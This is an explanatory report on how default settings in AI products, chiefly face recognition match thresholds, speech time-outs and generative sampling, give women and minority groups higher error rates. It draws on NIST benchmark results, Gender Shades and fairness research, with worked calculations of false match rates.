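# How default settings in widely used AI products harm women and minority groups

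## What a default setting is, and the kinds of harm it can do to a group

A default setting is a value or behaviour that applies unless someone changes it. Products built on artificial intelligence (AI) contain many of them. For example, face recognition software reports a match above a set score, a voice assistant stops listening after a set length of silence, and a chatbot uses a preset model when the user has not picked one. Developers choose most of these settings before release, and the organisations that buy the products choose some of the rest for their staff or customers.

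A setting can suit one group of people better than another. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, face recognition has consistently worked worse on women than on men, and worse on Black people than on white people. A developer can cause such a gap without intending to, because tuning a setting for the best average outcome will fit it most closely to the people who supply most of the data.

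### Four kinds of default

The simplest kind of default setting is a numerical cut-off. A face recognition model gives any two photos a similarity score, and if the score passes a chosen threshold, the system reports that both photos show the same person. Anyone who unlocks a phone by face relies on such a threshold without seeing it.

To detect when a speaker has finished, a task engineers call endpointing, a voice assistant usually waits for a set length of silence. If someone pauses for longer than this time-out in mid-sentence, because of a stammer or while looking for a word in a second language, the assistant misses the rest of the request.

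Products also start with a model or language already selected: a dictation program may open in American English wherever its user grew up.

The last kind of default is whatever a system fills in when the user leaves something out. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper introducing a toolkit for testing AI systems for unfairness, gives an example from translation. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a translator that turns "O bir hemşire" into "She is a nurse" has added a sex that the writer didn't specify. Unlike a threshold, this kind of default usually comes from patterns in the training data, so there may be no setting for anyone to correct.

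### How often people change what they are given

Default settings matter partly because people rarely change them. The best-known evidence is in *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), a usability researcher's account of an experiment from the early days of personal computing. Spool's team asked Microsoft Word users to email in the file that stored their settings and received several hundred. Fewer than 5% of the users had changed any of the more than 150 options. Word then shipped with automatic saving switched off, and the users the team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. In fact, it was off because a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody ever supplied the real values.

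Another study of word processors seems to contradict this, although its figures also show that most individual defaults survived. Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, followed 101 registered users of WordPerfect for 28 days, without telling them that customisation was the subject, and then copied their configuration files. Ninety-two percent had customised something, with an average of 9.1 changes each, but the study counted a good deal as customisation, including the use of macros (recorded sequences of commands). Only 37% changed the interval between automatic backups, the setting with the most obvious stakes, and only 4% changed the pull-down menus. People changed what was easy to reach and what got in the way of their work, and the heaviest users changed the most. This study is better documented than Spool's, which gives no exact sample size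 and included only people who chose to reply.

Recent ChatGPT figures show the same pattern. Before August 2025, a menu in plain view let users choose a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Only 1% of non-paying users had queried one, according to Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025), which took the figure from a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed many of the older models, daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's numbers as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). These daily figures can miss people who switched only occasionally, and publicity around the launch may account for part of the rise.

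People leave settings alone for several reasons, according to a columnist in MSDN Magazine (2011), Microsoft's magazine for programmers. Some do not know that they can change a setting, some do not know where to start, and the rest think it is more trouble than it is worth or fear breaking something that works. Developers choose defaults to suit the bulk of their users. In SAS's *The default settings are not good enough* (2011), a developer gave the objective as the best results "for the largest percentage of users". That aim is sensible, but it does not address how the defaults affect everyone else.

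All of these studies concern settings that users could change. With many AI defaults, the people affected cannot change those settings because they are not the customers. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined the market in which large technology companies rent out ready-made AI services, such as speech recognition or image analysis, to other businesses. The users of these services are organisations, often without AI expertise, and they have little or no control over the model. One provider's bias can therefore recur in every application that its customers build.

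Where the organisation does have a choice, its choice becomes the default for everyone it deals with. For example, a police force that picks a match threshold for face recognition applies it to every person whose face it searches. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to flag suspected shoplifters, which led to wrongful accusations. The Federation of American Scientists attributes these partly to the company's decisions about where to install the system, which photos to load and how to train staff. Shoppers could not change any of these decisions.

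### Classes of harm

A fairness-related harm is a worse outcome or worse treatment that members of a social group receive because of how an AI system behaves. The usual classification of these harms comes from work that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented in 2017. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), they distinguished allocative harms, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, from representational harms, which concern how a system portrays a group. Crawford also presented the distinction that year in a keynote at the main machine-learning conference. Gizmodo reported her complaint that machine-learning researchers generally used "bias" for a statistical property of estimates or samples and talked less about unequal effects on people.

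Wallach went on to co-write Microsoft's white paper, which has five classes in place of two.

| Class of harm | What happens | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | The system withholds an opportunity, a resource or information | A résumé screener that learned from a mostly male workforce passes over women |
| Quality of service | The product works less well for one group | Face recognition often fails on people with particular skin tones |
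| Stereotyping | The output repeats a social stereotype | The Turkish sentence becomes "She is a nurse" |
| Demeaning output | The output insults people | A chatbot picks up hate speech from malicious users |
| Over- or under-representation | A group appears too often, too rarely or not at all | An image search for "chief executive officer" returns mostly men |

Microsoft defines these harms by their effect on people rather than by their cause, because prejudice, insufficient data and careless design are hard to tell apart and tend to make one another worse. This definition suits default settings well because a default threshold that fails Black women harms them whether or not anyone foresaw the failure.

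These classes of harm can overlap. *Fairness*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, counts poor quality of service as a form of allocation harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the current guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, separates the two because a product can work worse for someone without withholding anything from them. The separation is useful here because most defaults involve no formal decision. For example, dictation software that garbles a woman's sentences does not deny her anything. But if a computer-scored job interview uses the same software, the garbled sentences may keep her from getting the job. The quality-of-service harm then becomes an allocation harm, even though the setting is the same.

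Fairlearn's guide adds that allocation and quality-of-service harms are the easiest to measure. Researchers have probably studied them most for that reason, so the amount of evidence on each class of harm is a poor guide to how much it matters. Microsoft warns that the cumulative effect of individually minor harms can be "extremely burdensome".

### Whose data make up the majority

This report groups women with minorities because what matters for a default is who is in the majority in the data that developers used to build, tune or test the product. Women can be a minority in that data even though they are half of humanity.

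Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photos that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007, shows how far the two can diverge. It became a standard test of whether software could match faces outside the laboratory. Its makers gathered pictures of people in the news, and the only condition was that an automatic detector had found the face. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) reports that the collection has 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, and that 10,256 of the photos show men and 2,977 (22.5%) show women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that people who later labelled the images by eye judged most of the faces to be white, male and under 60.

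Labeled Faces in the Wild contains more photos of men because the news coverage it drew on did, not because anyone set out to exclude women. Any accuracy score averaged over its photos therefore gives men's faces more than three times the weight of women's. Developers at first had no easy way to notice this, because the original release had no subgroup data. Crowd workers later added perceived gender, race and age, according to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The proportion varies with the source of the photos. Women make up 40% of the people in a subset of IMDb-Face, another large collection, according to *How Unique Is a Face* (2021).

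A group can also be scarce in data because it is small. The textbook chapter gives the example of Sikhs, who make up less than 0.2% of the US population. Even a random sample would contain very few of them. Better sampling would bring women up to half of a face collection, but a developer who wants enough Sikh faces has to look for them specifically. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) estimates that people with typically feminine names now account for over half of consumer use of ChatGPT, but a product with mostly female users can still contain components that its makers tuned on mostly male data.

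### How to count the errors

Face recognition has two uses. One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate, and one-to-many matching searches for a single photo in a collection, such as a file of police mugshots. Either can wrongly match photos of different people or fail to match photos of the same person.

A false match occurs when the system judges that photos of two different people show the same person. If a tester compares 10,000 pairs of photos of different people and the system calls 20 a match, the false match rate (FMR) is 0.2%. A false negative occurs when the system fails to match two photos of the same person. If it misses 30 of 1,000 such pairs, the false negative rate is 3%. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false negatives, so choosing a threshold also means choosing who bears the errors. A false negative on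 a phone locks out the owner, while a false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the collection that still return someone. It can be far higher than the false match rate of the same software, because each search makes many comparisons. A false match rate of one in a million looks negligible at a passport gate, but in a search of 100,000 faces, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, if the comparisons were independent.

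The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "She will call you back on Monday morning" and the software writes "She will call you bank on Monday", it has substituted one word and dropped another out of eight, so the rate is 25%. All words have equal weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the".

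A difference between groups can be reported as an absolute gap (one rate minus the other) or a relative gap (one rate divided by the other), and the choice can change a reader's impression of its size. Face-matching error rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is ten times the first. Word error rates of 20% and 40% differ only by a factor of two, but the higher rate means 20 more errors per 100 words.

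### Default discrimination

These measures support the statistical explanation that a single cut-off produces different error rates because scores for different groups fall in different ranges. This explanation is sound but does not address where the data, the cut-off and the decision to release the product came from. Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, takes up that question. In *Race after Technology* (2019), she uses the term "default discrimination" for discrimination that "grows out of design processes that ignore social cleavages".

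Benjamin's opening example is a driver in Brooklyn whom Google Maps directed onto "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" because the software read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. She points out that engineers had worked hard to get computers to read Roman numerals, a problem they thought worth solving, but had not accounted for the name of a Black political leader. In her view, such errors, which most people would call glitches, are evidence of whose needs set the priorities, whatever any individual programmer intended.

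Word's autosave setting was an accident, but an accidental default lasts only until it bothers someone with the power to fix it. Spool found that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40% of them, so the people who build software are the least likely to live with its defaults. If they also come from a narrow range of backgrounds, as Benjamin argues, a fault that doesn't affect people like them can last a long time.

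Her argument helps explain why the same groups fare worse in product after product, since random oversights would not do this. It also casts doubt on whether more data will always help. Crime-prediction software learns from records of where police have already patrolled, so adding more such records repeats the pattern. In other cases, companies already had the means to fix the problem. Google searches for "Black girls" once returned pornography and later returned pictures of Black women who had founded well-known organisations. Benjamin argues that Google had always had the technical capacity to make this change but had lacked the awareness and the incentive.

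The book is weaker evidence of how common these harms are. Benjamin relies on striking cases, many of them second-hand, and The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology*, a review, found that this could make the book feel "more like a literature review than a focused thesis". Cases picked because something went wrong cannot show how often things go wrong, and "Malcolm Ten" on its own could have a simpler explanation, that the parser misreads any unusual name. Error rates for each group could distinguish between these explanations. Benjamin and the statisticians also disagree about what to fix. A statistician who finds a gap will want to rebalance the data or move the threshold, while Benjamin would start earlier, with who decides what the product has to get right before it ships.

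## Why one setting for everyone gives groups different error rates

Training adjusts a machine-learning system to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Each example usually counts the same, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. The system learns less about that group, and its scores for the group shift. Applying the same threshold to everyone then produces unequal error rates.

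### Training for the lowest average error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the overall error as an average of the groups' errors, weighted by size:

overall error = (A's share × A's error) + (B's share × B's error)

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the training examples and group B supplies 5%. If an adjustment lowers A's error rate by one percentage point and raises B's by ten, the average error rate falls by 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, so training keeps the adjustment.

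This imbalance can grow over time, according to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). People who get poor results from a speech recogniser are more likely to stop using it. The next version is then trained on less data from their group and works even worse for the members who remain. In the paper's simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Chance made one group slightly smaller, each retrained model fitted the larger group a little better, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group was left. The simulation assumes that users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, so it does not apply to people who have no choice about using a system.

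### How scarce data blurs a group's faces

Face recognition software uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of several hundred numbers, called its representation. The similarity score measures how close two lists are. Training adjusts the network so that lists for photos of the same person become closer and lists for different people move further apart. To separate different people, the network must learn which features distinguish them, and it has few examples to learn from when a group has few faces in the training data.

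The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme case of a network trained on photos of only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another. It would then give photos of two other Black people too high a similarity score.

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error falls as data accumulate:

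group error ≈ a × n_g^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from everyone, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate for each task. The constant c is the error that no amount of data removes. The rest of a group's error can fall with more data from other people as well as from the group itself. If p is 0.5, a group needs four times as many of its own examples to halve the part of the error that depends on them.

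The formula also implies that neglecting small groups can be a mistake even for a developer who cares only about average error. Early examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones. If the constants are the same for every group, the lowest average error therefore comes from over-representing small groups in the dataset. With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply 25% of the examples.

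Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provide some indirect evidence that training data matter. In 2019, NIST tested algorithms submitted by companies and found that false matches were generally more common for Asian faces than for white faces. But *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports the reverse for East Asian faces in a number of algorithms developed in China. The most likely explanation is that developers train on the faces they can most easily collect, but outsiders cannot check this because companies rarely disclose their training data.

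### One threshold, two error rates

When a face recognition network separates the members of a group poorly, it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks differences in error rates between groups, false match rates differ when an algorithm's scores are higher for one group than for another.

The shift would do no harm if the threshold moved with it, but a system usually can't adjust itself to the person in the photo, according to NIST's 2025 slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. Buyers often use the threshold the developer recommends, which the developer may have chosen in trials on a different mix of people.

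A worked example shows how much a small shift can matter. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 in group A and 0.8 in group B. True matches have a mean of 7 and the same standard deviation in both groups. The two curves for different people overlap by about 69%, so a plot of them would not look alarming. The false match rate is the part of the curve above the threshold:

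FMR = 1 − Φ((threshold − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A threshold of 4.0 is 4 standard deviations above A's mean but only 3.2 above B's. The false match rates are about 0.00003 for A and 0.0007 for B, which is 22 times as high.

| | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million comparisons, group A | 32 | 0.8 |
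| False matches per million comparisons, group B | 687 | 32 |
| Absolute gap, per million | 655 | 31 |
| Relative gap | 22 times | 40 times |
| True matches missed, either group | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Raising the threshold to 4.8 gives group B the false match rate that A had before. The absolute gap shrinks to about a twentieth, but the ratio grows to 40, because a normal curve falls proportionally faster the further it is from its mean. At a threshold of 2.0, the ratio would be only 5. The higher threshold also makes the system miss 1.4% of true matches in both groups, up from 0.1%.

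Real systems usually run at strict thresholds, so nearly all their false matches come from the far end of the curve. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balancing the training data can therefore bring the groups' average scores closer together without equalising their errors. NIST found ratios between 10 and 100 for many algorithms in the 2019 tests, so the ratio of 22 is not extreme.

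In practice, the curves can also differ in width. If B's standard deviation were 0.8, the two groups would have equal false match rates at a threshold of 4.0. B's rate would be higher below that threshold, and A's would be higher above it. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), an analysis of the NIST results by the technology think tank ITIF, reports a similar reversal in at least six of the most accurate search algorithms, which had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. A gap that a tester measures at one threshold may therefore not hold at the threshold a customer uses.

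Published results can also hide the effect of a shared threshold, because many researchers report accuracy after giving each group its own best threshold, which few products do. Linghu and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same network on photos from four ethnic groups. With separate thresholds, the larger network looked fairer, because the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups was 0.67 percentage points, down from 0.93 for the smaller one. With one threshold for everyone, the larger network looked less fair, because inequality in false match rates rose from 0.64 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (all the errors in one group). This inequality also rose on two other sets of test photos.

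### From one comparison to a search

The earlier figure for a search of 100,000 faces came from a general formula. If N comparisons are independent, they all avoid a false match with a chance of (1 − FMR)^N, so the false positive identification rate is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Suppose police search a collection of 1,000 people for someone who isn't in it, and everyone in the collection belongs to that person's group. At a threshold of 4.0, the search returns a false match about 3% of the time for group A and 50% of the time for group B. With 10,000 people, the rates are 27% and 99.9%. The ratio between the groups falls from 16 to less than 4, but only because B's rate cannot go above 100%.

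The example uses a collection from one group because false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and similar ancestry. In a mixed collection, a group's error rate also depends on how many of its members are included. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in which the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the collection returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the collection. Adding more women would raise their rate further, so a group that is scarce in the training data and common in a police file has two disadvantages.

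NIST warns that this formula is wrong for some search algorithms. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores in the same search. Others organise the collection in advance so that the software can go quickly to the most similar faces without comparing the photo with every one. With some of these methods, false positives may barely increase as the collection grows. A buyer therefore cannot work out a search system's error rates from one-to-one results without knowing how it searches, and NIST advises testing searches separately.

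### When absolute and relative gaps matter

After NIST published its 2019 results, the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, argued that face recognition worked far better across racial groups than press reports had suggested. The ratios between groups looked large, but most false match rates were below 1%. The worked example can support the same argument, since few people would be alarmed by a system that, at a threshold of 4.0, correctly rejects 99.997% of pairs of strangers in group A and 99.93% in group B.

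How much the difference in error rates matters depends on how the system is used. If it unlocks phones, about one stranger in 32,000 could open the phone of someone in group A, and one in 1,500 could open the phone of someone in group B. Few strangers try, so the absolute risk is small for both groups and the difference hardly matters. But if a shop compared each visitor with a watch list of 1,000 people from the visitor's own group, it would falsely flag about 31 of every 1,000 innocent visitors from group A and about 500 of every 1,000 from group B. NIST gives much the same explanation of why such low error rates matter.

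The absolute gap between two groups' error rates is the better guide to how many more people a system will harm in one group than in the other, provided the rates come from conditions similar to real use. The number harmed also depends on how widely the system is used. The Federation of American Scientists points out that organisations use systems more widely as they improve, so the number of errors can rise while the error rate falls.

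The relative gap is more useful when those conditions are unknown. NIST measures false matches on good, front-facing portraits, while police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The Federation argues that a large ratio on good photos may predict a large absolute gap on bad ones, where errors of every kind are more common. Some evidence supports this, but researchers have few large collections of poor photos with reliable identities to test it on.

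Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. If a test finds one false match in group A and ten in group B, the ratio is ten, but one more false match in group A would cut it to five. A report that gives the ratio, the absolute difference and the error counts lets readers judge how much weight to give the gap.

### Why "a doctor" brings up the commonest kind of doctor

When someone asks an image generator for "a doctor", the system has to fill in a sex, an age and a skin colour that the request left open. Thresholds do not explain how it fills them in. If 70% of the doctors in its training data are men, the share of men in its pictures of doctors can be much higher than 70%.

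The simplest reason is that some systems always give the most likely answer. If 70% of the doctors in the data are men, such a system will show a man every time it is asked for a doctor. By the usual measure of error, this is the right policy. Always guessing "man" for doctors drawn at random from the data is wrong 30% of the time. Guessing "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30% of the time is wrong more often: (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 42%. The same reasoning applies to a translator that must choose one pronoun for a nurse in a Turkish sentence.

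Hashimoto and colleagues, who were not writing about generative systems, give a mathematical example of how abruptly a small difference in group size can change a shared answer. Half of a system's users want the answer −1, half want +1, and everyone must get the same answer. Minimising the average squared error gives 0, halfway between them. Minimising the average absolute error gives −1 as soon as the group that wants −1 is even slightly larger.

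Most chatbots and image generators draw at random from the possible answers, but developers often increase the chance of the likely ones to make the output more reliable. In a text model, they do this with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose "he" has a 70% chance and the only alternative has 30%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "he" stays at 70%. At 0.5, it becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and near zero it approaches 100%. This calculation is exact only when a single word determines the outcome. Many image generators have a comparable setting, guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

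Better data would not fix this, because a model trained on data that exactly matched the medical profession would still overrepresent whichever sex was in the majority, which for nurses is women.

### Whether unbalanced data is the whole cause

If unbalanced data were the only cause of unequal errors in face recognition, balancing the data would remove them. The training set BUPT-Balancedface was an attempt to balance the data. Its 1.3 million photos show 7,000 people in each of four categories, which its makers labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

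Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained a network on equal numbers of people from each racial category and tested whether it could tell if two new photos showed the same person. It was correct for 80.7% of Caucasian pairs, 75.3% of Indian pairs and 71.7% of both African and Asian pairs. A mix with 30% African faces produced more even results with the same average accuracy, but a mix with 28% was hardly better than the balanced one, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. Accuracy was still lower for African than for Caucasian faces in every slightly skewed mix.

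One reason is that the photos of different groups can differ in other ways even when their numbers are equal. Gwilliam and colleagues measured the photos and found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training set than in the test photos. This may be why a network trained only on Asian faces did worse on Asian faces (71.8%) than networks trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on Caucasian faces (76.4%). But face size cannot explain everything, because the widest gap was between African and Caucasian faces, which were of similar size in the training set.

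Linghu and colleagues compared training on the balanced set with training on a larger, unbalanced set from the same source. On one collection of test photos, inequality in false match rates was 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after unbalanced training, so balance reduced the inequality considerably but did not remove it. On another collection, both figures were 0.64. This tie is weak evidence that balance made no difference, because the scores on this collection move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if the whole test had produced only about a dozen false matches.

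Test photos can mislead in the same way as training photos. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) found that brightness, head angle and image quality varied widely even in test collections with equal numbers of people from each group. They built a new collection in which these were more alike. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that for white men in an older balanced collection from the same source, and 16 times in the new one. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30. Photo conditions seem to explain much of the measured gap for Asian women, but little of it for Black women.

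Wu and Bowyer also removed label errors, which can make error rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Testers will count a correct match as false if one person's photos are filed under two names, and will count a missed match if the software correctly tells apart two people filed under one name. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records, which would make the software look less accurate for people from those countries.

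Lighting and camera position mostly affect missed matches. According to NIST, two photos of the same person can look different if there is too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, or if the camera isn't adjusted for someone very tall or very short. Sirotin (2021) reported in slides that same-person scores varied with people's characteristics in at least 43% of the 148 commercial systems tested. Scores were higher for lighter faces and lower for taller people and people who wore glasses. Camera height and exposure are default settings too, and staff can often correct them on site. But these corrections are unlikely to have much effect on false matches, which NIST finds are unequal even in excellent photos.

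More data from a group does not always help that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave trained models further training and varied one group's share of the new data from 0% to 100%. A model that read chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the new data included any. A model that looked for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on any from that source. The researchers argue that the difference depends on how far apart the groups already are in the model's representations. A model that represents two groups in much the same way can apply what it learns from one to the other, but otherwise it needs examples of both.

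The training objective also causes unequal error rates, separately from the data. Linghu and colleagues kept the balanced photos and changed only the training rule, putting more weight on separating the different people who looked most alike within each ethnic group. On one test collection, inequality in false match rates fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in the larger network, but only from 0.44 to 0.42 in the smaller one.

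## Benchmark tests of face recognition and face analysis

A benchmark tests many systems under the same conditions so that buyers and researchers can compare their scores. Since 2019, NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition algorithms and published separate error rates for different demographic groups. "Gender Shades" first drew wide attention to differences in error rates between groups in 2018. It was a much smaller study, and it tested gender classification, a kind of face analysis, rather than face recognition.

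### Gender Shades

In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software that classifies people in photos as male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology and counting the three darkest types as "darker". They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

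| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Average error rates hid most of the disparity. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of all faces and 10.7% of women's faces, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women's faces. Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so skin type alone did not reliably predict errors either. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, without a confidence score, so their customers had no threshold to adjust.

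The sample was small but large enough to detect differences of this size. With about 270 darker-skinned women in the sample, Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for that group has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A more serious concern was that African and Nordic parliaments might photograph their members differently. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, and error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women. The study could not establish which facial features caused the errors. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Black and white people's faces can differ in structure as well as skin tone, and that researchers do not yet know which differences matter.

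Grother and colleagues at NIST objected that commentators widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. A gender classifier assigns a single photo to one of the categories its developers built in, while recognition software compares two photos without using such categories. An error rate of 34.7% in guessing women's gender therefore does not predict how often a police search will return the wrong woman. The findings about gender classification still stand, and Microsoft soon improved its product's results for Black women by rebalancing the training data.

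### How NIST compares groups

Companies choose whether to submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photos that it does not release. For the 2019 report, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

In its current one-to-one tests, NIST sets a threshold for each algorithm that produces an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000 comparisons. It then applies the same threshold to every group, comparing photos of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions give 50 false match rates for each algorithm. Matching the pairs makes the test harder, since most false matches occur between similar people, and more realistic, since an impostor at a passport gate would probably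 carry the passport of someone similar.

According to an annex to the 2019 report, NIST took each threshold from a separate experiment with pairs of mugshots and then applied it to the other photos. The overall rate is therefore not the average of the 50 group rates, and rates for closely matched pairs can exceed 0.00003 in every group.

To compare women with men, NIST takes the geometric mean of the women's rates across the 25 combinations of age group and region, which is the 25th root of all 25 rates multiplied together. It does the same for men and divides one result by the other. A geometric mean limits the influence of groups with extreme rates. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, it is 1 in 1,000, while the ordinary average is about 1 in 200.

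Each combination has equal weight, however many people belong to it. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that an airport would have four times as many false matches among women. NIST also publishes several other summary measures, and *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research showing that no single fairness metric is reliable.

### False matches vary more than misses

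In the 2019 report, false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photos, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, they were most common among American Indians, and rates were also high for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men across the algorithms and sets of photos, although sex made less difference than race. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

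False negatives followed a different pattern. On mugshots, Black and white people had the lowest rates, while Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. On border photos, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to how the photos are taken. Police take mugshots with a standard setup designed to produce good pictures of people of every race, while border staff have little time and less control over their surroundings.

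Misses also depend on how much a face has changed. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from NIST, reports that a 2024 search algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when ten years had passed since a photo taken in their early teens. At other ages, men are easier to recognise than women. A second attempt can often correct a miss at a passport gate, but it does not help someone whom a search has falsely matched.

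Searches usually show the same group differences as one-to-one comparisons, but in 2019 a few developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives. More recent results also vary widely. In slides from December 2025, NIST points to one algorithm that returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, and another whose false match rate for every group was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women.

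Part of the factor of 200 arises because the collection held more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). If every comparison within a group had the same chance of error, adjusting for this difference would reduce the factor to about 60.

### The March 2025 results

The Federation analysed the one-to-one results that NIST published in March 2025. The most accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65 and about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Before rounding, the women's rate was 358 times the men's.

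Averages across the ten most accurate algorithms were less extreme:

| Comparison | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | About 23 |
| Women to men | About 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | About 2.9 |

These averages help explain the figure of 358. If the effects of birthplace, sex and age multiplied, the combined ratio would be 23 × 4.6 × 2.9, or about 307. The figure of 358 therefore describes people with three disadvantages at once and is a poor summary of the overall gap between Black and white people. For the same algorithm, the ratio between all West Africans and all Eastern Europeans was about 17.

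The effects accumulate similarly in an algorithm from Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, its false match rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on region of birth, according to Grother's slides. Among Nigerian women over 65, it was about 1 in 72, according to NIST's 2025 slides. NIST had already noted in another annex to its 2019 report that women over 65 often had the highest false match rates.

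In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms' results on established tests were converging and that competition was shifting towards performance across demographic groups and on difficult photos. After NIST's September update, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders had changed but demographic disparities remained.

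### How much the ratios can tell a buyer

The extreme ratio is the least certain of these figures because, as the Federation warns, there is less data on narrow groups. It also compares the highest and lowest of 50 estimates, and chance tends to exaggerate extremes. Averages over ten algorithms are steadier, but all ten were tested on the same photos, so any peculiarity in the photos could affect every result.

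Mislabelled photos are unlikely to explain the highest false match rates. They could produce a rate of 1 in 50 only if one in every 50 pairs of records showed the same woman under two names. They could matter more for the lowest rates, where a few extra matches make a large proportional difference.

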